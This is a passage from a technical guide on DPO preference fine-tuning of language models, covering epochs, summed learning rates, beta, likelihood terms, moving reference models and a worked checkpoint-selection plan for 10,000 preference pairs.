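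Lambert and colleagues also settled on one epoch for Tulu 3. All the runs below used a batch size of 128, a length-normalised beta of 5 and a linear schedule:

| Model | Pairs | Peak learning rate | Updates | Summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 271,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,120 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tulu 3 70B | 334,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,610 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 150,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,170 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
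| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 200,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,560 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 260,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,030 | 10.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last column adds up the learning rate over all updates, assuming that it falls to zero by the end. Adam changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so the sum is a rough upper limit on how much any weight can change. This limit is about 22 times as high for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B as for Olmo 3 Think 7B, although both trained for one epoch. Copying the epoch count from a published recipe therefore does very little to set the amount of training.

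The best learning rate can also change with the pairs. On an early data mix for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave an average score of 72.7 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ gave 71.2. On the final mix, the lower rate did better, scoring 74.4 against 71.1. These look like single runs, and SFT scores at that size varied noticeably between seeds, so the reversal is suggestive at best, but it is still a reason to tune the rate again after changing the data.

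One epoch was also the usual setting in *When Data is the Algorithm* and in the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues (2026). Leng and colleagues (2026) tested their models on maths every 100 updates. For the final results, they compared the best checkpoint on those tests with the last one and reported whichever scored higher, which slightly inflates the reported result. Longer runs still occur on narrow tasks, such as the five epochs in *LLMAdBench*.

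The convention of training for one epoch has only modest evidence behind it, mainly Tulu 3's comparison of one epoch with three at a single learning rate. The three-epoch default in Hugging Face's DPO tool has even less, since it is inherited from the company's general-purpose trainer, which uses three epochs for any task. The documentation lists the defaults that the DPO settings change, and the number of epochs is not among them.

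### Learning rate, batch size, beta and schedule

Doubling the learning rate raises the limit on how far the model's weights can move as much as doubling the number of epochs does. If a second epoch improves the answers, the learning rate may simply have been too low in the first.

Halving the batch size without changing anything else doubles the number of updates per epoch and so lengthens the training. The model usually moves less than twice as far, because gradients from smaller batches are noisier and successive updates partly cancel.

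Adam cancels most of beta's effect on the first few updates, so beta matters only once the gaps between chosen and rejected answers have grown. A high beta then limits how much later epochs train the model on pairs it has already learned, but the remaining training is mostly on pairs it still ranks wrongly, some of which are mislabeled.

Wrong labels may be common. *When Data is the Algorithm* compared five datasets and found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of them. The reward model makes mistakes too, so the remaining labels are doubtful rather than certainly wrong. The researchers built a new mix that left out such pairs, along with poor prompts and duplicates. It was 30% smaller than Tulu 3's dataset, and training on it gave higher scores on key benchmarks. They didn't test it over several epochs, but removing doubtful pairs ought to matter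 more when training would otherwise repeat them.

The learning-rate schedule determines when in a run the model changes most. Someone who plans three epochs and keeps the checkpoint from the end of the first gets a model that never had the small final updates of a complete one-epoch run. Comparing complete runs of different lengths avoids this problem.

### Adding a likelihood term on the chosen answers

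Developers can add the likelihood term from the previous section to ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where λ sets the strength of the term and |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. The term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answers, and its push doesn't weaken as the margin grows.

For a chosen answer of 250 tokens, with beta at 0.1 and λ at 1, the DPO loss initially pushes up the answer's log-probability with a strength of 0.05, which is beta times the pair's weight. The likelihood term pushes with a strength of 1/250, or 0.004. By the time the log-ratio gap reaches 50, DPO's push has fallen to about 0.0007, and the likelihood term is six times as strong. In a long run over the same pairs, training would gradually turn into SFT on the chosen answers. That should stop their probability from collapsing,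 but it also gives the model more chance to memorise them.

In Leng and colleagues' experiments, the term prevented their group losses from collapsing and also helped when the model wrote fresh answers to maths problems during training. In that setting, ordinary DPO raised Qwen3 4B's average maths score to 43.5% without the term and 45.7% with it. But Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIPO* that adding a likelihood term to ordinary DPO had only a marginal effect.

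Part of the difference may come from how strong the likelihood term is relative to DPO's push on the chosen answer. Leng and colleagues used a length-normalised loss, and at their lowest beta, 2, the two were already equally strong at the first update. In the 250-token example, the likelihood term starts out only about a twelfth as strong. The same λ of 1 can therefore change one training recipe much more than another.

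The case for the likelihood term also depends on the chosen answers being worth copying. In the experiments of Leng and colleagues, training Olmo 3 7B on the good answers alone raised its average over all benchmarks from 39.0 to 42.7. But for Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, while using the same kind of answers as the chosen side of DPO pairs made it better. A likelihood term could have undone some of that gain. One could check for this problem with a short SFT run on the chosen answers before adding the term.

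### Updating the reference model

DPO normally measures change against a frozen model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference model follow the model in training. They tried two ways of doing this. A hard update copies the current weights into the reference model every τ updates. A soft update blends the two after every update:

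$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

One argument for resetting the reference model during training is that the loss becomes nearly flat as margins grow, so if the chosen answers have started to lose probability, little in the loss will reverse the fall. Copying the current model into the reference sets every margin back to zero, where the loss is curved again.

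It also removes a brake. A pair the model has already learned regains the full weight of a new pair, and beta restrains only the movement since the last copy. One would expect this to make overtraining worse, yet the published scores improved. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, and KTO is a related loss that treats each answer as good or bad on its own:

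| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, frozen | Soft | Hard | ArenaHard, frozen | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |

The gain for DPO is large on both benchmarks. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report that, at the same KL divergence from the original SFT model, a smaller Pythia model gave better answers when the reference moved. This suggests that moving the reference changes the direction in which the trained model moves away from the SFT model, as well as how far it moves. But the researchers didn't design these comparisons to test repeated pairs, so the scores don't show whether a moving reference makes a second epoch safe.

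Updating the reference model too often makes the results worse. GPT-4 compared Reddit summaries from Pythia 2.8B models trained with and without updates. With α at 0.8, ordinary DPO won 75% of the comparisons and the updated version won 19%, probably because the reference followed the model so closely that it barely restrained it. With a hard update every 64 steps, ordinary DPO won 60% to 30%. With an update every 512 steps, the updated version won 47% to 42%. The paper reports that improvement as statistically significant, but by a simple count of wins on 500 prompts, the lead is only about 1.3 standard errors.

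Hugging Face's tool includes the method but leaves it off by default. When it is turned on, the default settings update the reference every 512 training steps by mixing in 60% of the current weights, which matches neither of the published versions. On a small dataset, training may end before the first update.

### New answers to old prompts

Instead of repeating a pair, a developer can have the current model write new answers to its prompt and rank them. Shen and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback's prompts, using 60,000 pairs and one epoch each time. PairRM is a small reward model that compares two answers:

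| Answers from | Ranked by | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average characters | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 20.4% | 16.5% | 1,664 | 14.4% |
| UltraFeedback | PairRM | 20.8% | 16.4% | 1,623 | 13.6% |
| The model itself | PairRM | 23.7% | 25.2% | 2,198 | 17.6% |

The last two rows use the same prompts and the same judge, so the change in answers probably caused the gain. The raw win rate rose by 8.8 points but the length-controlled one by only 2.9, and the answers became 35% longer, so much of the apparent improvement was probably due to length. Lambert and colleagues also found that including the SFT model's own answers in the pairs raised Tulu 3's average score over using only other models' answers.

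Shen and colleagues then repeated the process in rounds. In each round, the latest model generated new prompts and several answers to each, PairRM picked the best and worst answers, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs for one epoch. The trained model then generated the next round's data and served as its reference model. With the total number of pairs held constant, many small rounds reached a higher peak than a few large ones, and training was more stable. The answers also grew much longer. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or 78 updates at their batch size of 256, because smaller rounds added little.

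This is good evidence for refreshing data often, but it doesn't isolate the effect of new answers, because each round also used new prompts and a new reference model.

Pairs are harder to train on when the model writes both answers, because the answers tend to be more alike. Shen and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.86 between the chosen and rejected answers in such pairs, against 0.64 in UltraFeedback. Pairs of similar answers are prone to likelihood displacement, so a developer who regenerates answers should monitor the probability of the chosen ones and may need one of the length penalties or filters described earlier.

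### A worked decision with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a team has an 8-billion-parameter chat model that has just finished SFT and 10,000 human-labelled preference pairs, each with a different prompt. New labels are expensive, but unlabelled prompts are plentiful.

The team removes duplicates and rereads the pairs that a reward model ranks differently from the label. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 10,000 pairs remain. The team holds out 400 and trains on the other 9,600, which gives 150 updates per epoch at a batch size of 64. It also sets aside 2,000 unlabelled prompts, half for choosing checkpoints and half for a final test.

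It then runs ordinary DPO with beta at 0.1, for one epoch and for two, at four learning rates. Each run completes its own schedule. The table gives the summed learning rates:

| Peak learning rate | One epoch (150 updates) | Two epochs (300 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

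Two epochs at one learning rate have the same summed learning rate as one epoch at twice the rate. If two epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ beat one epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁶ but only tie with one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁶, the first run's rate was too low, and the team has no reason to repeat the pairs. The range goes up to 4 × 10⁻⁶ because Mahadik and colleagues got their best chat answers at that rate in runs of about 470 updates. At the training speed of Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, all eight runs would take about 34 processor-hours and cost roughly $70.

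The team saves a checkpoint every 50 updates, 36 in all. Hugging Face's tool saves every 500 by default, so these runs would otherwise leave nothing to compare except the final models. At each checkpoint the team generates answers to 250 of the selection prompts and records:

- the win rate against the SFT model, according to an AI judge
- the average length, and the share of answers that are unfinished or repetitive
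- the KL divergence from the SFT model
- the loss, reward accuracy and per-token log-probability of the chosen answers on the 400 held-out pairs.

A win rate on 250 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough to discard bad checkpoints but not to rank good ones. The team retests the best few on the other 750 selection prompts, runs benchmarks for any skills the chatbot must keep, and reads some answers. The held-out loss and log-probabilities help explain a bad result, but the team doesn't use them to choose the checkpoint.

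Finally, the team compares the best one-epoch model with the best two-epoch model on the 1,000 unused prompts. Lambert and colleagues kept a set of unseen benchmarks for the same reason, to measure how much their choices had overfitted the benchmarks they used during development. The standard error is now about 1.6 points. If the two-epoch model wins 51.5% of comparisons, the team keeps one epoch. If it wins 54% or more, the second epoch is worth adopting, provided that the lead holds after correcting for length and rerunning with another random seed, and that scores on the skill benchmarks haven't dropped. If the best one-epoch run used the highest learning rate in the grid, the team should try a higher one before attributing the improvement to the second epoch.

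Some of these steps have much better support than others:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Choosing checkpoints by judged answers instead of loss | Evidence from several studies and model sizes |
| Saving checkpoints within the first epoch | Evidence that quality can peak early; the interval of 50 is arbitrary |
| Tuning the learning rate for each number of epochs | Indirect evidence that the best rate depends on the data and length of the run |
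| Checking doubtful labels first | Some evidence from one-epoch runs |
| Starting from one epoch | Mostly habit, with some support from Tulu 3 |
| Beta of 0.1, batch size of 64, linear schedule | Habit |
| Reading answers before the final choice | Habit, though it favoured the Olmo 3 model that later did better in reinforcement learning |
| Requiring 54% | Statistical convention |

If the second epoch fails the test, the team can still reuse its prompts by having the one-epoch model write new answers and a reward model label them. The team would first check how often the reward model agrees with people on the 400 held-out pairs. If they agree on little more than half, the new labels would be nearly random, and the money would be better spent on more human judgements.
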